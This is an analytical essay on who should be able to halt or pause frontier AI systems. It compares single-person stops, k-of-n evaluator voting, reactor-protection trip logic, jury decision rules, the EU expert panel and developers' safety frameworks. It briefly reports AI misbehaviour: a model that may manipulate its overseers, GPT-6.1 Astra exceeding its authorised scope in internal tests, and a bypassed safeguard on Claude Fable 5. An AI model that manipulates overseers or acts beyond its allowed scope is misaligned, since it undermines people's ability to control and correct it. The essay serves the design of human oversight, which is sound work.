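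A right to stop the system also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez gives the example of the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. On 27 February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and a few tried briefly to help, but none pressed the button, even though it was marked and the danger was visible. A transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. When many people share a power, each may expect someone else to use it, so a company that lets all its staff stop a model should also name a few people who have a duty to stop it.

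### An outside supervisor with a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to give an outsider one way to stop the system. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. Neither promised evaluators the power to halt anything. Under OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier AI, the outside evaluator also "cannot block deployment", according to *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

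*Who Can Say No?* proposes a supervisor, which is an independent team inside each laboratory with employee-level access, separate funding and the authority to halt certain actions. The team would first take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If those steps failed, the team could use its authority to halt the action. The person holding that authority would not report to the chief executive, so the company could not dismiss them for using it.

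The stop would cover a short published list of actions: starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). Of these, only the agents could already be running. The list does not include withdrawing a chatbot from the public, so a contract that covered deployed systems would need another clause. The steps before the stop would also be slow in an emergency. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave the detailed rules for later, but they mention a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, a fast right of appeal, and a published record of every override, naming the person responsible and the reason.

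They also demand evidence that the stop works, because an untested stop is "a claim, not a fact". A company should show that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or else admit that neither has happened. They cite the Swiss regulator FINMA, which had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years. It never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They therefore want the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, as well as its decisions to act.

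They would rather judge a supervisor by how many decisions changed after a challenge than by how many stops it orders, because frequent stops could mean either that the supervisor is vigilant or that earlier controls were poor. They present their examples from other industries as illustrations and do not claim that the arrangements would work for AI.

### One person to start a halt, more people to extend it

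Hastings-Woodhouse works out the steps in more detail. She wrote her report for a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work) and runs it as a single project. She takes no position on whether this should happen.

Under her plan, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can have a training run halted by going through just one contact, who carries out the instruction. Senior staff take turns as the contact and stay away from the model during their turn, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the person who called the halt might have to send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat looks credible, it goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer halts need approval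 from more senior people.

To resume, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board make minor, reversible decisions by simple majority and major decisions that may be irreversible, such as resuming a halted training run, by supermajority.

These two requirements conflict when the board is divided. Suppose the board has five members, and extending a halt takes three votes while resuming takes four. If two members want to extend the halt and three want to resume, neither side has enough votes. The outcome depends on the default, which any company that copies the plan would have to choose in advance. If the system resumes by default, a halt needs three votes to last beyond the first hour. If it stays off by default, one engineer and two board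 members can keep it off indefinitely.

The plan also concerns training runs, which have no customers. Halting one wastes time and computing power, whereas pausing a product can leave a hospital or a bank without a tool it relies on. Separate rules for starting and extending a halt still make sense for deployed systems, but the initial halt might have to be shorter or cover fewer uses.

A half-fictional proposal from an online forum goes further. A small group of vetted people would watch each AI project, and any one of them could vote to halt it. The public would learn of the vote at once, but nobody could find out who cast it. This anonymity removes the fear of punishment but also makes it impossible to question the objector. As a compromise, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff who disagree with a safety decision have a surrogate argue their case, which would share their reasons without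 revealing their names.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) presents the main objection. It imagines twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead, which affects everyone. This can happen even if all twenty mean well. When any member of a group can act alone, the most mistaken member decides, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone who is badly mistaken.

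False alarms become more common as evaluators join a panel on which any one member can pause the system. If ten evaluators each independently have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly seeing a danger, at least one will call a pause in about 40 per cent of harmless cases (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Bostrom and colleagues apply the curse to people who block an action as well as to people who take one. They treat a veto as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", and cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Their argument therefore also covers a single objector, though supporters might reply that an objector only refuses to let something continue. They suggest that people in this position share their evidence first, adjust their own estimate for the chance that they are the outlier, or accept a majority vote.

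The 40 per cent figure assumes that everyone acts on their own impression without considering the others. An online essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, works out what happens if they do. An evaluator's objection matters only when nobody else has objected, and the others' silence is a sign that the worry is mistaken. But if everyone who saw a danger stayed silent for this reason, their silence would not be evidence of safety, and it would make sense to object. Each evaluator who sees a danger should therefore object only some of the time. In the essay's example, fifteen people are each right three times out of four, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the chance of a problem is one half. Each person who sees a reason to act should then do so about 15 per cent of the time.

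| Fifteen evaluators, each right 75% of the time (illustration) | Harmless system stopped | Dangerous system stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who sees a danger objects | 99% | Almost always |
| Each objects about 15% of the time | 43% | 82% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 98% |

Restraint cuts needless stops by more than half but lets through about one danger in six. The majority vote is far better on both counts, provided all fifteen have examined the danger and there is time to vote. People who favor letting a single objector stop the system worry mostly about cases where neither condition holds.

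### Whether the curse applies to a pause that others can lift

The countries in the example cannot undo what one of them has done. Bostrom and colleagues say that if others can reverse an action, the problem remains "in a milder form". People waste effort undoing mistakes, some harm may occur before anyone notices, and the two sides may keep reversing each other.

The curse therefore affects how often needless pauses start much more than how long they last. If a separate panel reviews every pause and wrongly confirms only one needless pause in a hundred, the 40 per cent falls to 0.4 per cent for long pauses. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) makes a similar point about drug research. A chemist with a promising molecule should usually pass it on even if it shows signs of side effects, because later testing is meant to catch them. An evaluator who calls a one-hour pause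 can rely on later reviewers in the same way.

Who may lift a pause matters as much as who may start it. If any one of ten people can restart the system, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of thinking that a real danger is harmless, someone will restart a dangerous system 89 per cent of the time. The unilateralist's curse then applies to restarting the system. Letting one person start a pause therefore protects people only if restarting requires agreement or a decision by one designated body. Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority meets this condition, but it also makes needless pauses harder to end.

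The unilateralist's curse could also be useful in an organisation that is too reluctant to stop a system. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They accept that where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the total amount of such action closer to the right level. A developer that earns money from a model every hour is probably under such pressure not to pause it. That is a reason to accept some needless pauses, but it doesn't establish how many.

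### Misuse and repeated alarms

Someone could also call a pause in bad faith. An evaluator with ties to a competitor might stop a model in the week of an important launch, or an employee might do so to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers an alternative that is harder to abuse, in which staff can only request a pause and a review team must answer quickly. She still thinks an immediate halt is the most cautious policy, because she cannot rule out dangers that unfold within hours or minutes. Requiring senior approval to continue a pause beyond the first hour would limit what a saboteur could achieve.

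A time limit is not enough if the same person can call another pause as soon as the first one ends. A company could require a second person's agreement for a repeat pause based on the same evidence, and let one person call another pause when new evidence appears. But if the reviewers dismissed a real danger the first time, the person who saw it would need someone else to agree before pausing the system again on that evidence.

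Recorded reasons discourage misuse in another way. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor keep the names of people who raise challenges, while the public sees only a summary. Reviewers would judge a decision by whether the person disclosed the evidence and admitted the uncertainty, whatever the outcome. That standard would protect an honest objector who turned out to be wrong, but not someone who invented the evidence.

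Even alarms raised in good faith could wear people out if most of them prove false. Toyota's experience is encouraging. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a factory where workers pulled the cords almost constantly but the line rarely stopped, because there was about one team leader for every eight workers. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) recounts that workers give up pulling the cord when firms install one but keep the supervisors busy with other jobs.

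AI developers would find this level of response harder to provide. A team leader can often see at once whether a part is loose, but specialists may need days to find out whether a model really helps with weapons. The number of needless pauses also depends on how often the evaluators review the system. If the ten evaluators above reviewed a harmless system every month, with independent errors each time, they would cause about five needless pauses a year, which a trained team could probably handle. If they reviewed it every day, they would cause about 146. Limits on repeat objections would prevent few of these, because most would come from different people making honest mistakes.

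## The case for requiring several evaluators to agree

Requiring a second evaluator to agree would prevent most mistaken pauses. In the last example, ten evaluators who reviewed a harmless system every month caused about five needless pauses a year. If a pause required two objections, they would cause about one a year.

Supporters of this rule argue that serious problems are so rare that a single warning is probably a false alarm. The panel described earlier had a base rate of 1 per cent, a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. If one evaluator gives a warning and nobody else has looked, the chance that the problem is real is only about 7 per cent. If a second evaluator then examines the system independently and gives the same warning, the chance rises to 39 per cent, and a third such warning raises it to 84 per cent. Supporters therefore want a second opinion before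 a restriction cuts off a user such as a hospital.

Requiring several evaluators to agree also protects against sabotage. A rival would have to control the required number of evaluators to force a pause, and a developer could block one only by controlling so many that too few remain to approve it.

| Votes needed to pause, out of five | Evaluators someone must control to force a pause | Evaluators someone must control to block a pause |
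|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Each extra vote required makes a pause harder to force but easier to block. A developer's rivals may occasionally want to force a needless pause, but the developer has a more constant motive to block one because it earns money from its system every day. The fear of capture therefore supports requiring two or three votes but weighs against requiring all five.

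Finally, a pause is easier to defend if several bodies support it. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reports that the US government acted against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after Amazon researchers bypassed one of the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same things, but it restored access only after two weeks of negotiation. If three independent laboratories had checked the finding first, both sides would have had better evidence, but the flaw would have stayed open during the checks.

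### How four sensors shut down a nuclear reactor

Engineers have used rules of this kind for decades to shut down nuclear reactors. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, describes the system in one family of American plants. The system has four separate channels, each with its own sensors for quantities such as cooling water pressure. In each channel, an electronic comparator checks the reading against a limit. For high pressure, the limit is 2,400 pounds per square inch, with an early warning at 2,350.

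When a reading reaches the limit, the comparator cuts the power to a set of relays, which counts as a vote to shut down. Four channels make six pairs, and a separate circuit monitors each pair. If both channels in any pair have voted, that circuit opens the breakers that feed the magnets holding up the control rods. The rods then fall into the core and stop the reaction, which engineers call a trip.

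The two votes needed to shut down a reactor must concern the same quantity. If one channel reports low pressure and another reports low water flow, the reactor keeps running. A board voting on an AI system would have to decide in advance whether one objection about pathogens and another about hacking count as two votes for a pause or as one vote each on separate concerns.

The NRC manual explains why simpler designs are worse. With a single sensor, one fault can prevent a necessary trip. With two sensors, either of which can trip the reactor, one fault can cause a needless trip, and only one sensor is left while technicians test the other. If two votes out of three are required, a single fault can neither prevent a necessary trip nor cause a needless one. But to test a channel in that design, technicians put it in the tripped state, so one vote from either of the others shuts the reactor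 down. With a fourth channel, technicians can bypass the one they are testing and still have a two-out-of-three system.

With all four channels in service, one broken sensor does little harm. If it sticks at a safe reading, the other three channels can still supply the two votes needed to shut the reactor down. If it sticks at a dangerous reading, the reactor keeps running until another channel also signals danger. The system needs electricity to keep the reactor running, so a complete loss of power also shuts the reactor down.

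### Comparing needless trips with failures to trip

Engineers calculate separately how often a system will trip for no reason and how often it will fail when someone needs it. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, sets out formulas for both. For a rule that requires k votes from n identical sensors, leaving out faults that affect several sensors at once, they are:

Needless trips per year = n! / ((k − 1)! × (n − k)!) × sᵏ × rᵏ⁻¹

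Chance of failing when needed = n! / ((k − 1)! × (n − k + 2)!) × (d × T)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹

Here s is the number of false danger signals one sensor gives per year, r is the time in years needed to repair it, d is the rate at which a sensor silently stops detecting danger, and T is the time between tests. The table assumes one false signal per sensor every ten years, repairs that take a hundredth of a year, one silent failure per sensor every fifty years, and a test every year.

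| Votes required (illustration) | Needless trips | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | Once in 10 years | 1 in 100 |
| One of two | Once in 5 years | 1 in 7,500 |
| Two of two | Once in 5,000 years | 1 in 50 |
| Two of three | Once in 1,700 years | 1 in 2,500 |
| One of four | Once in 2.5 years | 1 in 31 million |
| Two of four | Once in 830 years | 1 in 125,000 |
| Four of four | Almost never | 1 in 25 |

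Requiring two votes instead of one in a four-sensor system nearly eliminates needless trips, while failures to trip remain very rare. Requiring all four votes is worse than having a single sensor, because a silent fault in any one of them then disables the system.

Real systems do less well, mainly because of shared faults. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System* used records from 1984 to 1995 to estimate that the automatic system in one design would fail about 2.2 times in 100,000 demands, and that shared faults would cause about 95 per cent of those failures. The estimated failure rate falls by about three quarters when it includes the chance that an operator shuts the reactor down by hand. Reactor protection therefore relies only partly on voting, since a person can also stop the reactor without waiting for two sensors to agree.

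Needless trips matter even when safety comes first, according to Ye, because operators lose trust in a system that trips too often and may switch it off. Each restart is also another chance for human error. IEC 61511, an international standard for industrial safety systems, requires designers to state the highest rate of needless trips they will accept, although Ye finds that engineers often overlook this requirement. An AI developer could likewise write down how many needless pauses a year it will tolerate, which would make the choice of k easier to check.

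### Where the reactor comparison fails

A reactor sensor measures a well-defined quantity against a set limit. Everyone agrees what pressure is, and technicians can calibrate a sensor against a known standard or compare it with the other three. If one channel reads 2,400 and the rest read 2,200, that channel is probably faulty.

Evaluators have no common scale for measuring how dangerous an AI system is. Suppose one laboratory concludes that a chatbot gives real help with making a pathogen, and three others conclude that it only repeats what textbooks contain. The first laboratory may have made a mistake, or it may have asked better questions. A vote cannot settle which, so the laboratories need to compare their tests before anyone dismisses the lone result as an error.

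Technicians can feed a sensor a false signal and see whether it responds, so they can learn how often it fails without waiting for an accident. A company can check its evaluators similarly by planting known problems in test systems, but new kinds of danger may not resemble the planted ones. Unlike sensors, evaluators can care about the result, so they may base their votes on what they expect others to do or stay away from a difficult vote.

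### The EU's scientific panel

The closest existing arrangement for AI is the scientific panel of independent experts that the European Union's AI Act set up to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They can send the Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if a model meets the law's conditions for systemic risk, which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

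The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60, for an alert, on the grounds that an alert could have significant consequences for the company concerned. Milder steps need fewer members. Any member may start preparing an alert, three members may ask the chair for a hearing with stakeholders, and a third of the panel can authorise a request for documents from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse the request.

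The panel can use an alert to make the AI Office consider a danger, but it has no authority to pause or restrict a model. Within two weeks, the Office must either close the alert or decide to use the Commission's powers, such as demanding information, evaluating the model or requesting measures from the developer. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and if the Office asks for more information, the alert is incomplete until that information arrives. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, which brings duties such as reporting serious incidents.

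Thirty-one votes is a high threshold for an alert, which only calls for an official to look at the evidence. That is far less disruptive than a pause, and the arithmetic supports requiring fewer votes for milder actions. The panel also covers many subjects. If only ten members know enough about biology to judge a warning about pathogens, at least 21 others must rely on their judgement before the alert can go out. A majority of the members with relevant expertise would be a more sensible threshold.

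### Hassabis's proposed standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test frontier models for dangers involving cyber attacks, biology, deception and autonomous action. TechCentral reports that he modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community.

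The proposal concerns review before release. At first, companies would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before launch. Later, a model would have to pass review before anyone could deploy it in the US market. TechCentral expects flaws discovered after release to go through a managed repair process. This leaves open who would vote on withdrawing a model that passed review and then proved dangerous.

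A majority of independent members doesn't guarantee an independent decision. On a hypothetical board of nine with five independent experts, where five votes block a release, the experts can block one without other members' support only if all five attend and agree. If one is ill, the other four need a vote from industry, government or the open-source community. If blocking a release required a unanimous vote, any industry member could prevent it.

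The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, warned that a standard without penalties is only a suggestion. Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of 2026. In mid-July, its enforcement powers, the details of its board and whether Chinese developers would take part were all still undecided.

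### When voters stop following their own evidence

The calculations so far assume that evaluators vote according to what they found. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why this assumption may fail when a decision must be unanimous. They wrote about juries, but their reasoning also applies to a panel that can pause a system only if all five members vote to do so.

If a member has found nothing wrong, her vote changes the result only when the other four vote to pause, because otherwise the system keeps running whatever she does. She can therefore reason as if the other four have all seen a danger. With the evaluators in the running example, four warnings and one clean report mean a 90 per cent chance of a real problem, so she should vote to pause even though her own tests suggest that the system is safe.

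If everyone reasoned like this and always voted to pause, the votes would carry no information. Each member who finds nothing should therefore vote to pause only some of the time, at the rate that makes the other four votes just strong enough evidence to leave her indifferent between pausing and not pausing. If a missed problem is 100 times as harmful as a needless pause, that rate is about 59 per cent.

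| Rule and behaviour, at a cost ratio of 100 (illustration) | Real problems missed | False alarms when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five, members follow their own evidence | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| Five of five, members follow their own evidence | 67% | 0.001% |
| Five of five, members vote strategically | 35% | 10% |

When members vote strategically, unanimity produces about twelve times as many false alarms as majority rule and misses six times as many problems. Under unanimity, strategic voting still does less total harm than honest voting because it catches more real problems, but the panel would do far better to require fewer votes. The size of the effect depends on the cost ratio. At a ratio of 10, members who find nothing should vote to pause only about a quarter of the time. The false alarm rate is then 0.4 per cent, lower than under majority rule, but the panel misses 55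 per cent of problems.

People do behave somewhat like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) had groups of three or six decide by majority or unanimity, with or without discussing the case first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own evidence pointed to innocence. But the groups still reached fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. Unanimity may therefore protect against false alarms better in practice than the theory suggests. The results are less reassuring about missed problems.

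Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, defends unanimity by pointing to mistrials and communication between jurors, both of which matter for AI panels. If a split panel must examine the system again, a member's vote can also be decisive when the other four want to continue, so the member can no longer assume that the other four have all seen a danger. And if evaluators share their test results before voting, they don't have to guess what the others found. However, Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as thinking that unanimity encourages discussion less well than some people had believed.

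The simplest remedy is to avoid requiring unanimity. If three of five votes are enough to pause, a member's vote is decisive when the other four are evenly split. The chance of a real problem is then about 20 per cent if she found a warning sign and 0.7 per cent if she did not. If missing a real problem is 100 times as bad as pausing needlessly, a pause is worthwhile when that chance is above about 1 per cent, so she does best to vote according to what she found.

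### When responsibility is spread too thin

A more ordinary problem with large panels is that members may not do the work. If a model were dangerous and each of the EU panel's 60 members had an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising this, any one member's vote would decide the outcome in fewer than one in a million cases. A busy professor could reasonably skip the technical report, and the panel would fail if most members did so.

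The European Commission's regulation makes this worse by providing pay for experts only when the AI Office has requested the task. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid, even though that is when an independent warning would be most useful. Paying them for that work would be a cheap improvement. A panel can also assign each warning to a named member, as the EU panel does for other tasks by appointing rapporteurs, and require all members to explain their votes in writing.

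Evaluators on a small panel have more reason to read the report, because each vote is more likely to decide the outcome. Under the three-of-five rule, each evaluator's vote is decisive in about 15 per cent of cases with a real problem, which should be enough to make most of them read it.

### Absent members and deadlock

Absences make the EU panel's threshold harder to reach, because an alert needs a majority of all members. If 20 of the 60 members do not reply, the alert needs 31 of the remaining 40. Members may not delegate their responsibilities. The panel has a reserve list, but the regulation provides for replacements from it only when the Commission has dismissed a member, not when a member is temporarily absent.

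The three usual remedies are a deadline, substitutes, and a default to pause if too few people respond. The table shows how they work on a panel of five that requires three votes. In this example, each person has a 70 per cent chance of answering by the deadline, regardless of whether the others answer or what the evaluators find.

| What happens when members are absent (illustration) | Real problems missed | False alarms when nothing is wrong |
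|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| An absence counts as a vote to continue | 39% | 0.3% |
| The system pauses if fewer than three answer | 23% | 17% |
| Each member has a substitute, who is equally hard to reach | 13% | 0.7% |
| Substitutes, and a pause if fewer than three answer | 12% | 1.3% |
| An absence counts as a vote to pause | 2.2% | 27% |

Absences among evaluators do more damage than most changes in the voting rule. Substitutes are the best single remedy here because they catch most of the problems missed because of absences and add very few false alarms. With substitutes in place, the panel rarely falls short of a quorum, so pausing the system by default when it does is a useful backstop. Without substitutes, that default would stop a harmless system about one time in six, though the pause could be short, ending as soon as enough members had voted to lift it.

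Nuclear reactors handle planned and unplanned sensor outages differently. When technicians bypass a sensor channel to test it, a trip (an automatic shutdown) requires signals from two of the remaining three. NRC rules forbid bypassing more than one channel at a time for the same trip, and plants keep only one bypass key available for each trip. But if a channel unexpectedly loses a power supply, the circuits that pair it with the others can behave as if it had already signaled a trip, so one more signal is enough. A panel overseeing an AI system could copy both rules by letting only one member take leave at a time and counting an unexplained silence during an emergency as a vote to pause.

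The EU panel's rules of procedure must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, members who did not respond would count as consenting instead of holding up the alert. A few active members could then issue an alert in the panel's name when the others had not read their evidence. This is more acceptable for a request to investigate than for an order to withdraw a model.

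Members can also cause a deadlock by asking for more evidence. Each request may be reasonable, but the system stays in use while the panel waits. A deadline that runs from the first warning solves this better than one that restarts with every question, provided the rules specify what happens when it passes. If the suspected danger is serious, temporarily restricting the affected use would protect people while the panel gathers the remaining evidence.

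### Captured members and suspicious agreement

If a pause requires unanimity, a developer that controls one panel member can block every pause. Under a three-of-five rule, it needs to control three. It might also try to prevent a quorum by keeping its allies away, which is another reason to pause by default when too few members respond. With that default and a quorum of three, three absentees could force a needless pause, but three members could already do that by voting for one.

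Some reactors use a different arrangement, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* calls "one out of two taken twice". Four sensors form two pairs, and the reactor shuts down automatically only if at least one sensor in each pair detects a problem. An AI company could similarly require one objection from a university laboratory and one from a government institute, so that nobody could force a pause by capturing a single organisation. But if one of the two groups consisted of the company's own employees, the company could use that group to block any pause.

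Capture can also make agreement misleading. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan studies the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. Dewan argues that this rule made sense where a ruler might control the court, because a captured court would convict unanimously whether or not the defendant was guilty, while a single dissent showed that the judges were independent.

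The same calculation applies to pauses. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival or a government controls all five evaluators and makes them vote to pause whether or not there is a real problem. With the usual base rate and error rates, the chance of a real problem is then only 25 per cent after five votes to pause, compared with 90 per cent after four votes and one dissent. Li and Hai show that shared errors can have a similar effect even when nobody controls the evaluators.

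It would be reckless to copy the Sanhedrin and ignore a unanimous warning about a dangerous AI system. Even a 25 per cent chance of a serious problem justifies a pause if missing a real problem would be more than three times as harmful as pausing unnecessarily. A better response to unanimity is to check how the evaluators reached it. The Sanhedrin's judges voted from the most junior to the most senior so that nobody could follow a superior. Members of an AI panel could similarly submit their findings separately, before seeing how the others voted.

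## The case for one accountable executive who decides after advice

A panel that counts votes uses only the conclusions of its members' reports, whereas a single executive can read the reports and question the evaluators before deciding, and remains personally answerable for the result. Frontier AI companies already work roughly like this, so the case for the arrangement is largely a defence of current practice.

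### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which recommends whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. This division of powers dates from December 2023, when The Straits Times reported it, shortly after the board briefly ousted the chief executive, Sam Altman.

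No step in this process requires a set number of votes. The advisory group's chair makes the group's final decisions when needed. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members, whose one-year terms it can renew. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The chief executive can therefore order a pause without waiting for anyone, but can also keep a system running before the advisers have finished.

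OpenAI's framework applies to new deployments and to significant changes in existing ones. If OpenAI finds evidence that a model's safeguards are failing, it promises to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but it does not promise to restrict the model in the meantime. For risks that develop quickly, the framework has a fast track in which the group's chair works with the leadership on an immediate response. The 2025 version also gave safety drills a lower priority, in favour of continuous attempts to break the safeguards. Those attempts test the safeguards but not whether staff can shut the model down outside working hours.

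OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European law, deals more directly with models in use. It describes response teams that investigate incidents and act to contain them, but it does not name anyone who may order a pause. For deployment decisions, it refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the older framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November the company wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Read literally, this is weaker than the 2025 text, under which the group reviews every deployment the framework covers. The Financial Times also reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which does the underlying work, but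 OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic and the other developers

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, requires a Risk Report every three to six months on all the company's publicly deployed models. Each report must explain how Anthropic decided whether to continue developing and deploying them. The policy therefore covers systems already in use, which OpenAI's main framework mostly does not, but these reports are too infrequent to help in an emergency. A May revision refined how the company updates its assessment of a single model between reports.

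In April Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside the company's management. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. These powers give the trust a say in how a decision is scrutinized, but no control over the decision itself.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
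| Who reviews the evidence and recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | Company staff, with outside reviewers for some Risk Reports |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a designee | The company's leadership |
| Who can overrule or check the decision? | The board can reverse it | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review |
| Does the policy cover a model already in use? | Mainly new or changed deployments, with a separate plan for incidents | Yes, through reports every three to six months |

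Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta also tie their decisions to what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve companies' policies. Google DeepMind looks for "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. Microsoft grades a dangerous ability from low to critical and uses the grade to help decide on deployment. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and nothing can reduce the risk.

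### What one person can do that a vote cannot

The best argument for a single decider is that evaluators differ in quality. A rule requiring k of n approvals counts every vote equally, but an executive who knows whose work to trust can give an excellent laboratory's advice more weight than a weak one's. The executive can also ask whether a milder restriction would be enough.

This advantage disappears if the executive acts as another approver in a hierarchy, applying a separate test after the panel recommends a pause. Suppose three of five evaluators must recommend a pause, and the executive then judges independently, with the same accuracy as one evaluator (a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent). False alarms fall from 0.86 to 0.09 per cent, but misses rise from 6 to 25 per cent.

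Supporters also point out that the company knows most about its own system, because it holds the usage records and unpublished test results and knows which customers would suffer from a pause. Outsiders see much less. When OpenAI brought in assessors from four organisations in November 2026, a safety researcher complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. But the company's information does not always reach the executive. For example, OpenAI took about two months to grasp the significance of the unauthorised traffic its engineers had noticed.

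The third advantage is speed. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded one evening that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model, and told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). An absent executive is also easier to replace than a missing quorum. If everyone has an independent 70 per cent chance of answering an urgent call, at least three of five panel members will answer 84 per cent of the time. If a chief executive and two deputies can each decide alone, at least one of them will answer 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³).

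OpenAI has fast controls for pausing its research work. Its staff are supposed to pause suspicious activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its "Control Room" can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If a company had equally fast controls for its public products, waiting for approval could easily be the slowest part of a pause.

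Finally, a named person can answer for the decision. If a panel of sixty voted to keep a dangerous model running, each member could truthfully say that one more vote would have changed nothing. A chief executive who made the same decision would not have that excuse.

Giving one executive the decision only works if someone can hold that executive to account. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, and within days he was back and the company was replacing much of the board. Whatever the merits of that dispute, its outcome may make later directors more reluctant to remove an executive. Accountability is also uneven, because customers notice a needless pause immediately, while a decision to ignore a warning stays hidden unless harm follows and someone traces it back. An executive who answers only for visible mistakes has a reason to pause too rarely. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose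 recording decisions not to act, which would help if someone outside the executive's control reads the record.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Executives sometimes act against their company's immediate commercial interest. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, cites the model as one that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Under OpenAI's published framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a designee.

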